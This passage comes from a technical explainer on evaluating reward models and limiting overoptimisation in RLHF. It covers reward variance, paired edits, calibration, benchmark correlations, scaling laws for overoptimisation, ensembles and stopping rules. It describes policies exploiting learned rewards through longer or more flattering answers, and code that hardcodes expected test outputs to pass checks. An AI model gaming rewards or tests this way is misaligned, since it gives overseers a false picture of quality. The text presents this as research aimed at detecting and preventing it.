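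Razin and colleagues explain such differences by reward variance, which is the average squared distance between the scores of the policy's responses and their mean. Here it is 0.00027 for the flat model and 0.116 for the steep one. They prove that the time needed to raise any reward by a given amount, including the true one, is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The actual time can increase by more. In the example, the flat model's variance is about 430 times smaller, which makes the minimum only 7.6 times longer, but optimising against it takes more than 20 times as long.

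Multiplying the flat model's scores by 20 would work for this one letter, but the same multiplier applies to every letter and could make training unstable where the scores are already well spread. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so their results don't just reflect differences in scale.

The best reward model also depends on the policy. For a weaker policy that writes gibberish half the time and A, B and C a sixth of the time each, the flat model has the higher variance, 0.203 versus 0.129, because it separates real summaries from gibberish so sharply. The first training step with the flat model raises quality by 0.045, compared with 0.032 for the steep model. Once training has eliminated the gibberish, the steep model becomes the better one to train with.

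Best-of-n reverses the result for the original policy because it uses only the order of the scores. With four draws, the flat model's picks average 0.837 in quality and the steep model's average 0.785. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

In Razin and colleagues' experiments with the Pythia policy, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in gold reward after one pass through the training prompts. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own outputs and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which was a version of the gold reward whose variance the researchers had deliberately reduced without changing its rankings. They also acknowledge that accuracy doesn't always correlate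 negatively with improvement.

High variance also speeds up training towards the wrong answer when the reward model is inaccurate. At first, training on some learned reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself, but with longer training the gains levelled off sooner and could reverse. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but the gold reward didn't rise to match because the model was inaccurate. No single reward model was best for every policy.

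Measuring variance requires no labels. The team scores eight summaries of each of several hundred letters and looks at the spread of scores for each letter. If the spread is small for letters with deadlines, training will improve those summaries slowly, if at all.

### Paired edits

A paired edit changes one feature of a response and leaves the rest alone. To test for length bias, the team takes 200 summaries, pads each with a sentence that tells staff nothing new, and compares the scores before and after. Other edits can turn a paragraph into bullet points or make a hesitant sentence sound certain.

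The sizes of these effects matter as well as their direction. Suppose padding raises the score by 0.5 and deleting the deadline lowers it by 0.3. A padded summary that omits the deadline then scores 0.2 higher than the original. At a KL weight of 0.1, training would multiply the odds of producing it rather than the original by 7.4.

To test whether the reward model favours agreement with the user, the tester has to edit the prompt, for example by adding "I think this tenant is exaggerating" to the request. The tester then scores the same two summaries with and without the remark, one that adopts this view and one that doesn't. Scores for different prompts aren't comparable, so the tester should measure how much the remark changes the difference between the two summaries' scores.

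A language model can make the edits easily, but it may change other things as it rewrites. As a control, the team can have it lengthen a summary and then cut the result back to the original length. If the score differs from the original's, rewriting itself affects the score. Planted mistakes can also be too easy to catch. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) built a factuality test from two kinds of error, and reward models did worse on the errors that language models made naturally than on those that researchers had told the language models to make.

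Paired edits can reveal label error because the team, not the raters, decides whether one version is better or the two are equally good. To find the cause of a bias, the team can show raters the same pairs. If the raters also prefer the padded summaries, the cause is label error; otherwise it is fitting error.

Existing benchmarks cover some of these features. Malik and colleagues mention RM-Bench for style and ReWordBench for typos. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Long-form RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model's judgements depend on response length and where an error occurs. A team that scores summaries of long letters should test error position too, by removing a fact from the first page in one version and from the second page in another.

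### Searching for the highest and lowest scores

Paired edits test only the features that someone thought of. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, searched without choosing features in advance. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 256,000 tokens for reward models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3.

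In a small Gemma-based model, the highest-scoring tokens included forms of "love", "wonder" and "hope". The lowest-scoring ones included "killers", "Hitler" and several slurs, but also "pathologist". The reward models tended to overrate common tokens, and they gave low scores to references to groups such as Black people and Jews. Christian and colleagues think training against harmful answers may have caused the low scores. A reward model could learn to penalise a group's name if the name appeared mainly in abusive responses that raters had rejected.

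Some differences between reward models come from the language models underneath them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "Love", and the one built on Llama to forms of "Freedom". Across ten reward models, the top ten tokens for those built on Gemma included an average of five words about relationships and none about individual achievement or freedom. For those built on Llama, the averages were 3.7 words about relationships and 2.3 about individual achievement or freedom.

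The researchers found the same split in the probabilities that the original Gemma and Llama models gave these words before any preference training. They also trained their own reward models on identical data, and the difference persisted. Both versions learned from the same raters' choices, so at least one must misrepresent the raters' preferences, which is fitting error. But one-word answers to an odd question are weak evidence about how reward models score paragraphs, and a higher rank for "Freedom" may have no visible effect on a summary about a boiler.

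A team can adapt the search to its own task. For example, it could append each of 500 stock phrases to 100 summaries and score all 50,000 results without any human labels. If "An engineer will visit on Tuesday" ranked near the top, the team would see that the reward model favours invented appointments.

### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the raters' choices. Across all pairs where it predicts an 88% chance that raters will prefer one response, they should prefer that response about 88% of the time. If they prefer it only 73% of the time, the gap between the two responses' scores is 2 when it should be 1. Training then shifts the policy as though the KL weight were half its actual value.

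If the score gaps are all too large by the same factor, dividing every score by that factor corrects them. Uneven errors are more serious. Suppose the reward model predicts 80% agreement but gets 65% when it favours the longer summary, and predicts 65% but gets 80% when it favours the shorter one. If the two cases were equally common, the overall figures would look fine even though the scores favour length. The team should therefore check calibration separately for cases where the model favours the longer summary and cases where it favours the shorter one, and do the same for other features that might bias the scores.

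Checking the reward model separately by confidence level and length requires more labels than an overall check. With 400 pairs in a group and 70% agreement, the margin of error is 4.5 points. Five confidence levels for each of two length groups make ten groups, which would require 4,000 comparisons, or $4,000 at $1 each.

RewardBench 2 tests a related property with questions that have several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct colours. Otherwise, training may push the policy towards always giving one correct answer, such as "red", more strongly than it pushes the policy away from wrong answers.

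### A best-of-n run judged by people

A small best-of-n trial can estimate the gain from training, and a larger one can also show whether the reward model's highest scores are trustworthy. For each of 100 letters, the team draws 64 summaries and picks the highest-scoring one among the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. People then compare each pick with a random summary of the same letter. If the picks' win rate rises between 4 and 16 but drops at 64, the highest scores are misleading.

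The summaries would take about 1.3 million tokens. If the judges earn $20 an hour and spend ten minutes on each of the 300 comparisons, their time costs $1,000. They should note what is wrong with the winning summaries, because training would probably amplify a fault that recurs among top-scoring responses. They need more time or knowledge than the original raters had to catch label error as well.

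Frick and colleagues plotted similar curves for up to 32 draws on problems with checkable answers. On a coding benchmark, the curves for many reward models fell as the number of draws rose.

Even 64 draws for each letter will miss very rare faults. A response with a probability of one in a thousand would appear for about six of the 100 letters, but one with a probability of one in a million would have less than a 1% chance of appearing at all.

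### How well benchmark scores predict the trained policy

Many teams skip these tests and choose an open reward model from a public leaderboard. Three studies compared reward models' benchmark scores with the performance of policies trained against them.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained four reward models and used each to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Training the smaller reward model on more preference data raised its score on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark at the time, from 61.0 to 79.8. But the resulting policy averaged 61.6 over a range of tests, compared with 62.2 for the policy trained with the original version. A larger reward model, trained on the original data, scored 73.6 on RewardBench and produced the best policy, at 62.8, mainly because of better mathematics. The starting policy had scored 56.8, so all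 four reward models helped, but their RewardBench scores didn't predict which would help most.

Of the three studies, only PPE had people judge the trained policies. Frick and colleagues had nine reward models each label responses to 8,000 prompts, then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each model's labels. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between anonymous models' answers, cast 12,190 votes on the results. The best copy scored 1216 against 1178 for the original model, which corresponds to winning about 55% of their head-to-head comparisons. Four copies scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring copy.

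Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on earlier Chatbot Arena votes predicted these results best, with an overall correlation of 0.77. With nine reward models, a 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and choosing the best of many measures also inflates the figure. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results, partly because the researchers had picked reward models that already did well on RewardBench, which left little variation for it to explain.

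The benchmark labels and the final votes also came from the same website. If its visitors overlook factual errors, a reward model that does the same will score well on both. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final votes for the style of the answers, their correlation with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while their correlations with accuracy on tests with checkable answers didn't change. DPO also needed only the reward models' rankings, so the experiment couldn't show whether low reward variance slows training.

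RewardBench 2 has the most data. On most of the test, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and the quality of the chosen responses. They then ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with an average score of 54.1 on the PPO tests. The best-of-16 and PPO columns in the table below are averages over different tasks, so scores can only be compared within a column.

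| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu, deliberately bad | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score also did best at best-of-16, but barely improved the policy under PPO. It was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a pretrained base with Tulu but had different later training. Malik and colleagues conclude that a team should use a good reward model's training recipe on its own policy's model family, instead of downloading the reward model. Low reward variance on Tulu's responses might explain the poor PPO results, though these scores alone can't confirm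 it.

Across all 17 runs, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about 0.72, but it falls to about 0.21 without the worst reward model, whose training data had reversed preferences. The benchmark can therefore identify a terrible reward model but is little help in choosing among decent ones. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, so their results don't show any later decline.

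Work from 2026 hasn't resolved the problem. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before judging and had similar scores on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. Each was used to train a copy of the same Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other's performance collapsed. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the link between reward model accuracy and policy performance poorly understood.

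Narrower benchmarks may predict better for their own tasks. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' criteria, and reports a significantly higher correlation with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, also checks its rankings against best-of-16. But it measures quality by how closely each chosen reply resembles a reference reply, so a good reply that took a different approach would score badly.

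### What each test can reveal

| Test | What it detects | What it misses | Can it reveal label error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Fitting error on familiar kinds of response | Rare responses and the size of score gaps | No |
| Public benchmark | A very poor reward model | How well the reward model suits this policy | Only where its answers are independently checkable |
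| Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | Fitting error where training will start | Responses that become common later | Only if the new judges know more than the raters did |
| Reward variance | Prompts on which training will be slow | Whether the scores are right | No |
| Paired edits | Bias towards the edited features | Features that nobody thought to edit | Yes, because the team decides which version is better |
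| Token or phrase search | Extreme scores that nobody expected | Faults that depend on a whole passage | Yes, if someone recognises that a high score is undeserved |
| Calibration | Score gaps that are too large or too small | Mistakes that most raters share | No |
| Best-of-n judged by people | Faults in high-scoring responses | Very rare faults and slow learning under PPO | Yes, if the judges know more than the raters did |

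## Deciding how far to optimise

Training for too long against a reward model that passes these tests can still ruin a policy, so the team must choose when to stop by setting the KL weight, the number of draws in best-of-n or the number of training steps. In experiments with human and simulated judges, quality rises and then falls as optimisation increases. These experiments suggest that stopping a little early does much less harm than stopping late, but none of them gives a stopping point that a team could copy for its own task.

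### What human judges saw

Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train several policies against one reward model, each with a different KL weight. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by the original posters. Light optimisation improved the policies' summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse even as the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

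One of these policies had reached a KL divergence of about 250. Given a post about a landlord who hadn't repaired a broken fridge, it wrote a summary that began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It used much the same phrases for posts about gymnastics and unemployment. The summaries kept the rough gist of each post but were long, strange and badly written.

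Because people did the judging, this is the most direct evidence that overoptimisation happens outside simulations. But labellers can't mark down faults they overlook, so true quality may peak earlier than their judgements suggest.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Plotting such a curve precisely takes a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a gold reward, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They held back a tenth of these for testing, trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest, and optimised a policy against each proxy.

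Two formulas fitted the gold reward well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficient a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they could be optimised against further before the gold reward fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results from up to 1,000 draws, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails for very small changes to the policy.

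Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. The KL divergence comes from the usual formula, log n − (n − 1)/n.

| Draws (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at 4 nats and disappears at 16. The curve is flat near the peak, so going from 16 draws to 147 adds only 0.10 to the gain while taking nine times as much compute.

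Some features of the curves don't depend on a and b. Stopping at half the peak's KL divergence gives 91% of the maximum gain with best-of-n and 95% with reinforcement learning. Stopping at twice the peak's divergence gives 83% and 92%. The gain falls to zero at four times the peak's divergence with best-of-n, and at about seven times with reinforcement learning. A team that is unsure where the peak lies should therefore aim below its best guess.

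A KL budget chosen for one method should not be reused for another, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both while the policy improved and while it got worse. Proxy reward is a better basis for comparing methods. Stiennon and colleagues found that people rated best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally when the two had the same average reward, although the PPO policy had moved further from its starting point. In the simulation, the two methods also looked more alike when plotted against proxy reward than against KL, but reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

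A larger policy didn't change the stopping point much. The gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, though the larger one gained less from optimisation because it started out better. The amount of data mattered more. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't.

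When Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty in PPO, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward, so its effect was like stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

The simulation includes only fitting error. The gold reward both supplies the labels and scores the results, so label error is zero by construction. The researchers name this as the study's main limitation.

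### How far the data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve changes with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They imagine a large pool of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given response suits a given prompt with probability p. If two prompts share many suitable responses, comparisons collected for one also help with the other, so p represents how well the data carries over between prompts. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they prove that

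gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

There are two ceilings here, and the lower one applies.

The KL budget sets the first limit on how far the average reward can rise. The starting policy chooses among suitable responses without knowing their quality, so its rewards follow the normal distribution. To raise the average, the new policy has to put more probability on the upper tail, which thins out very quickly. Raising it by x standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least x²/2 nats from the starting policy. A budget of K nats therefore allows a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations, which is 4 standard deviations for 8 nats.

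The second ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about responses outside this set, so their expected quality is only average. At best, the policy picks the best of the 2pM suitable responses. The best of N normal draws is on average no more than √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, which gives the logarithm in the formula. The extra 1 accounts for the option of falling back on an average response.

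Aouad and colleagues also show that a team could get close to these ceilings by choosing about √(2M) responses, or 77 for 3,000 comparisons, and comparing every pair. Exact labels would reveal the full ranking, and with noisy labels the team can rank each response by the share of comparisons it won, because random errors largely cancel out over many comparisons. For large budgets, the ceiling is at most about 1.4 times the gain from this method.

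The data ceiling rises very slowly:

| Overlap between prompts (p) | Ceiling with 3,000 comparisons | Ceiling with 300,000 comparisons | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.17σ | 5.16σ | 24% |
| 0.01 | 2.87σ | 4.17σ | 45% |

At $1 each, the extra comparisons would cost $297,000. The table also shows that 3,000 comparisons with complete overlap help as much as 300,000 with 1% overlap, since only the product pM matters. For the housing association, comparisons about something relevant to every letter, such as the value of stating deadlines, may help far more than a larger number about unusual cases.

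The two ceilings meet when K equals log(1 + 2pM). With p = 0.01, they meet at 4.1 nats for 3,000 comparisons and 8.7 nats for 300,000. Beyond that point, more optimisation can't raise the ceiling. But a team can't measure p for a real task, so it can't use the formula to calculate when to stop.

The theory also doesn't explain why quality falls. In the proof, the reward model scores each response at its expected gold reward given all the data. Optimising this score harder can never lower the expected gold reward; the gain only levels off. Real reward models use their data less perfectly, and any fall in quality must come from that difference.

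### Testing the data ceiling

To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues used an open reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward. They took 1,000 prompts from a varied public dataset, had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write 600 responses to each, and paired the responses to make 300,000 comparisons. They then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on datasets ranging from 600 comparisons to all 300,000. Every dataset had 300 comparisons per prompt, so the larger ones contained more prompts.

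They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n for many values of n, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy could reach. The returns from more data diminish sharply. For the smallest proxy with exact labels, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line.

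The exact form is less certain. A curve based on plain log M explained 99.0%, which is practically the same. The √log M curve was significantly better only for the two larger proxies with exact labels.

In another test, they drew each label at random using the Bradley-Terry formula, so the worse response sometimes won. This flipped 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The √log M curve still explained 95 to 96% of the variation, but a log M curve did about as well. The flips were most common between responses of similar quality. They were also independent of one another, so the test doesn't cover errors that raters share.

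The researchers got similar results when they reweighted the sampled responses with the exponential formula that solves the KL-penalised objective. But they never trained a policy, and reweighting can't produce responses outside the sample. PPO can move much further and find rarer mistakes. They also used the gold reward to find each peak, and a team without a gold reward would have to use human judgements instead.

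The experiment also differs from the theory. In the theory, a proxy has no information about responses that nobody compared. In the experiment, every test response was new, and the proxies could rank them only by qualities learned from other responses. The overlap p roughly represents this ability. The good fit is therefore stronger evidence for the slow growth than for the theory's explanation of it.

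### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

DPO fits its reward inside the policy, so a team has no separate proxy score to compare with quality, but quality still rises and then falls as optimisation continues. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summary comparisons. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which penalise errors differently, and tried seven KL weights with each. GPT-4, standing in for human judges, compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

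All three methods overoptimised as the KL weight fell. Runs with a small KL weight often did best after a quarter of a pass through the data and then got worse. A team that trains for a full pass by default could therefore miss the best version of its model.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, which has the same form as their best-of-n formula. The experiment therefore doesn't show which is right for DPO.

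The smallest policy overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it and showed little or no decline with IPO. Policy size had hardly mattered in the earlier simulation. The results probably differ because a DPO policy is also its own reward model, and larger reward models are less prone to overoptimisation.

The usual training statistics didn't indicate the best stopping point. For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the built-in reward correlated much with the win rate. For IPO they correlated weakly, but only because larger models had both better training statistics and higher win rates. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation, so the models weren't just learning to write longer summaries.

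Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* how DPO can go wrong even while it fits its data. DPO's loss depends only on the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, each measured against the reference policy. Suppose both responses start at 10%, and training cuts the preferred one to 1% and the rejected one to 0.001%. With a KL weight of 0.1, the difference between their rewards rises from 0 to 0.69, so the predicted chance that a rater would choose the preferred response rises from 50% to 67%. The loss falls, although the preferred response is now a tenth as likely. The 19% of probability that the two responses lost has moved to others that may never have appeared in the data.

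Most datasets have only one label per pair. If no response appears in more than one pair and the model is flexible enough, DPO can always improve its fit by pushing the probabilities of rejected responses closer to zero. Fisch and colleagues prove that the KL weight then affects only how quickly training approaches that point. Stopping early matters even more in this case, because the KL penalty doesn't hold the policy back in the long run.

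### Comparing the remedies with an early stop

A fair baseline for judging a remedy is a single reward model with optimisation stopped near the peak, since stopping there requires only the judgements needed to find the right point. Many remedies look good when the comparison is instead with a single reward model optimised for too long.

By that standard, a different penalty usually brings only a small benefit. In Gao and colleagues' simulation, the KL penalty had no measurable advantage over stopping early, and Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared penalty did only slightly better than a KL penalty. PPO also limits how far the policy moves in each update. Gao and colleagues found that this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they didn't know why.

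**Ensembles.** An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. They tried combining the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

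Suppose all five models give a complete summary a score of 1. Four of them give 2 to a summary with an invented appointment, and the fifth gives it −1. The second summary has the higher average, 1.4, but its lowest score is −1, and subtracting half its variance of 1.44 from the average leaves 0.68. The complete summary scores 1 on both of these cautious measures, so both methods choose it. If all five models had given the second summary a 2, every method would have chosen that one instead.

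The judge was again a gold reward model, this time with 7 billion parameters. With 12,500 draws per prompt, ensembles beat the average single model by up to about 30% when the labels were exact and up to about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. These figures overstate the advantage over optimisation against a single model stopped early, because the single models' results had peaked well before 12,500 draws. Under best-of-n, the cautious methods showed no decline, but averaging did when the labels were noisy.

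The PPO results are more useful. Without a KL penalty, the cautious ensembles still overoptimised, though less than single models did. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to stop the decline without noticeably reducing performance. A single model needed a weight of 0.2, which removed much of the gain. At every penalty weight that Coste and colleagues tried, the cautious ensembles did at least as well as a single model. An ensemble is therefore good protection for a team that can't check its policy often, but it can't correct label error, because all five models learn from the same labels.

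**Robust objectives.** *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) uses one reward model but assumes that its scores could be wrong by some total amount. Standard robust optimisation looks for the policy with the highest worst-case reward. The paper's method instead minimises regret, the gap between the policy's reward and the best reward available under the same errors.

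Suppose three summaries score 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and the errors in those scores could total 0.5. Maximising the worst-case reward gives the first two summaries a probability of 50% each, even though the first scores higher. Minimising the worst-case regret gives 70% to the first and 30% to the second. If the total error could only be 0.1, the regret method would give the first summary 100%. If it could be 2, the split would be about 53%, 43% and 3%, so the method spreads probability more evenly as the possible error grows.

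In training, the regret method adds a bonus to some rewards and allows for larger errors as the policy drifts. Its peak gold reward was 1.43, compared with 1.20 for PPO, 0.79 for standard robust optimisation, and 1.27 for GRPO, a common alternative to PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues compare peaks, so the regret method would still have won if every other method had been stopped at its best point. That is a stronger result than most, but it comes from one benchmark with a gold model as the judge. Too much caution can also be worse than none, as the poor score for standard robust optimisation shows.

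For DPO, Fisch and colleagues propose training a separate reward model first. The policy then learns to match the differences between that model's scores. Because these differences are finite, training doesn't keep pushing the probability of rejected responses towards zero. A more cautious version uses several reward models and tries to maximise the worst-case improvement across them. It performed about as well as DPO and IPO when the preference data was unbiased, and better than both when the data was biased.

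**Fresh labels.** Ensembles and robust objectives make better use of the existing labels. New comparisons of the current policy's outputs add information where the old reward model is least reliable. Gao and colleagues calculated what this might be worth. If a team covers the same total distance d in k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, their formula predicts an extra gain of

b × d × log k

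At the point where a single round would peak, two rounds would add 69% to the gain and four would add 139%. These figures are probably too high, because the calculation assumes that every new reward model is as accurate near the latest policy as the first one was near the starting policy, and that the distances covered in each round add up. The researchers didn't test either assumption, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short. A team with a fixed labelling budget would also have fewer new comparisons for each round if it ran more rounds.

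Stiennon and colleagues trained their final reward model on data that included about 12,000 comparisons involving summaries from policies trained with PPO against the previous one. Their PPO curve covers only that previous reward model, so it doesn't show how much later the decline began after relabelling. Even so, relabelling is the remedy with the best rationale when the problem is that responses are unfamiliar to the reward model. It can also reduce label error if better-informed raters make the new comparisons.

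### A stopping procedure

A team can find a reasonable stopping point by having people judge the policy as it trains. The housing association should again choose people with more time or knowledge than the original raters, such as staff who have handled the cases.

The team saves a copy of the policy each time its KL divergence roughly doubles, because copies that are closer together may differ too little for people to notice. With best-of-n, it can use 4, 16 and 64 draws instead. For each check, the newest copy and the best copy so far summarise 300 letters not used in training or earlier checks, including 100 with a deadline on the second page. Judges compare the two summaries of each letter without knowing which copy wrote which. In the first check, they compare the newest copy with the starting policy.

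The newest copy replaces the best one only if it wins at least 165 (55%) of the 300 comparisons. A copy that was no better would reach that threshold about 5% of the time, while one with a true win rate of 60% would reach it about 97% of the time. The team should also reject a copy that wins fewer than 40 of the 100 comparisons with late deadlines, even if it passes overall. A copy that was equally good on those letters would win so few about 2% of the time. Each check costs about $1,000, as much as the earlier best-of-n trial.

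Training stops the first time a copy fails, and the team keeps the previous best. This rule will sometimes stop training too soon, because a copy with a true win rate of 53% would pass only about a quarter of the time. But the measured curves are flat near their peaks, so the team would usually lose little. Waiting for clear proof of a decline would be riskier, because the margin of error with 300 comparisons is nearly six points, and a slightly worse copy would often look like a tie.

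If training stops while the summaries still have obvious faults, the team can collect a few thousand comparisons of the best copy's outputs. It should add them to the old data, retrain the reward model and continue training from that copy. It can also add the verdicts from earlier checks to the reward model's training data.

The last check compares the chosen copy with the best prompted baseline on 500 new letters. The copy has already won several rounds, perhaps partly by luck, so its earlier win rates probably overstate how good it is. With 500 comparisons the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points, so the copy needs to win roughly 55% of them. Ideally, the judges should be people whose verdicts weren't used to train the reward model. If the copy doesn't win clearly, the housing association should use the prompted baseline.

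## Recognising exploitation in trained and deployed models

Exploitation means that a policy gains reward, intentionally or not, through features that raters or the reward model overvalue. For example, a policy can pass every check in the stopping procedure because its summaries are longer or more flattering, even though they are no more useful to anyone.

Cheating on coded tests is a separate problem, and easier to spot than exploitation of a learned reward. If a program checks a solution by running it on three inputs, code that stores the three expected outputs will pass, but an engineer who reads the code will see the trick and can add more inputs. Training on a learned reward selects for outputs that impress readers, so they may also impress the person checking them.

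### Longer answers

Length is the easiest form of exploitation to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three kinds of preference: people's judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and AI-generated preferences about conversations (RLCD). To see how much of the reward gain came from length, they sorted outputs into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. They also ran PPO without a reward model, using a formula that rewarded outputs for approaching a target length.

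| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after PPO | 100 / 230 | 203 / 257 | 59 / 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. The Stack Exchange answers were already close to the length limit, so they had less room to grow.

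AI judges decided the win rates and may be biased towards long answers, but that can't be the full explanation. The longest of eight answers from the untrained WebGPT model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the policy trained on the length formula won 56% with 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference, because empty repetition would have taken the policy far from its starting point, so it had to add description instead. Some of what the length formula produced may therefore have been real improvement.

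Both label error and fitting error can make a reward model favour longer answers. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer would match 55.7% of the raters' choices, so the raters had a mild preference for length. The reward model's preference was much stronger. Among eight answers to the same question, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. If scores and lengths were normally distributed, the model would prefer the longer of two answers about 76% of the time. The two percentages come from different sets of answers, so the comparison is rough, but most of the gap is probably fitting error. The raters' preference is label error only to the extent that they chose longer answers that were no more informative.

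Singhal and colleagues also found how a mild preference for longer answers became a strong one. The reward model had learned to use length as a shortcut from a small set of easy examples. It was unsure about most of its training pairs, and the pairs it predicted confidently were mostly ones where the longer answer had won. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually picked the longer answer.

Penalising length during PPO, or raising the KL weight, produced shorter answers than standard PPO in most cases but usually lowered the win rate. Changing the data worked better in one case. Balancing the Stack Exchange comparisons so that longer and shorter answers won equally often produced a policy that averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the starting model, and beat the standard PPO policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same change cut the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, which suggests that it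 had learned little apart from length. These were small models from 2023, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but a team can sort any model's outputs into length bands.

### Answers styled for votes

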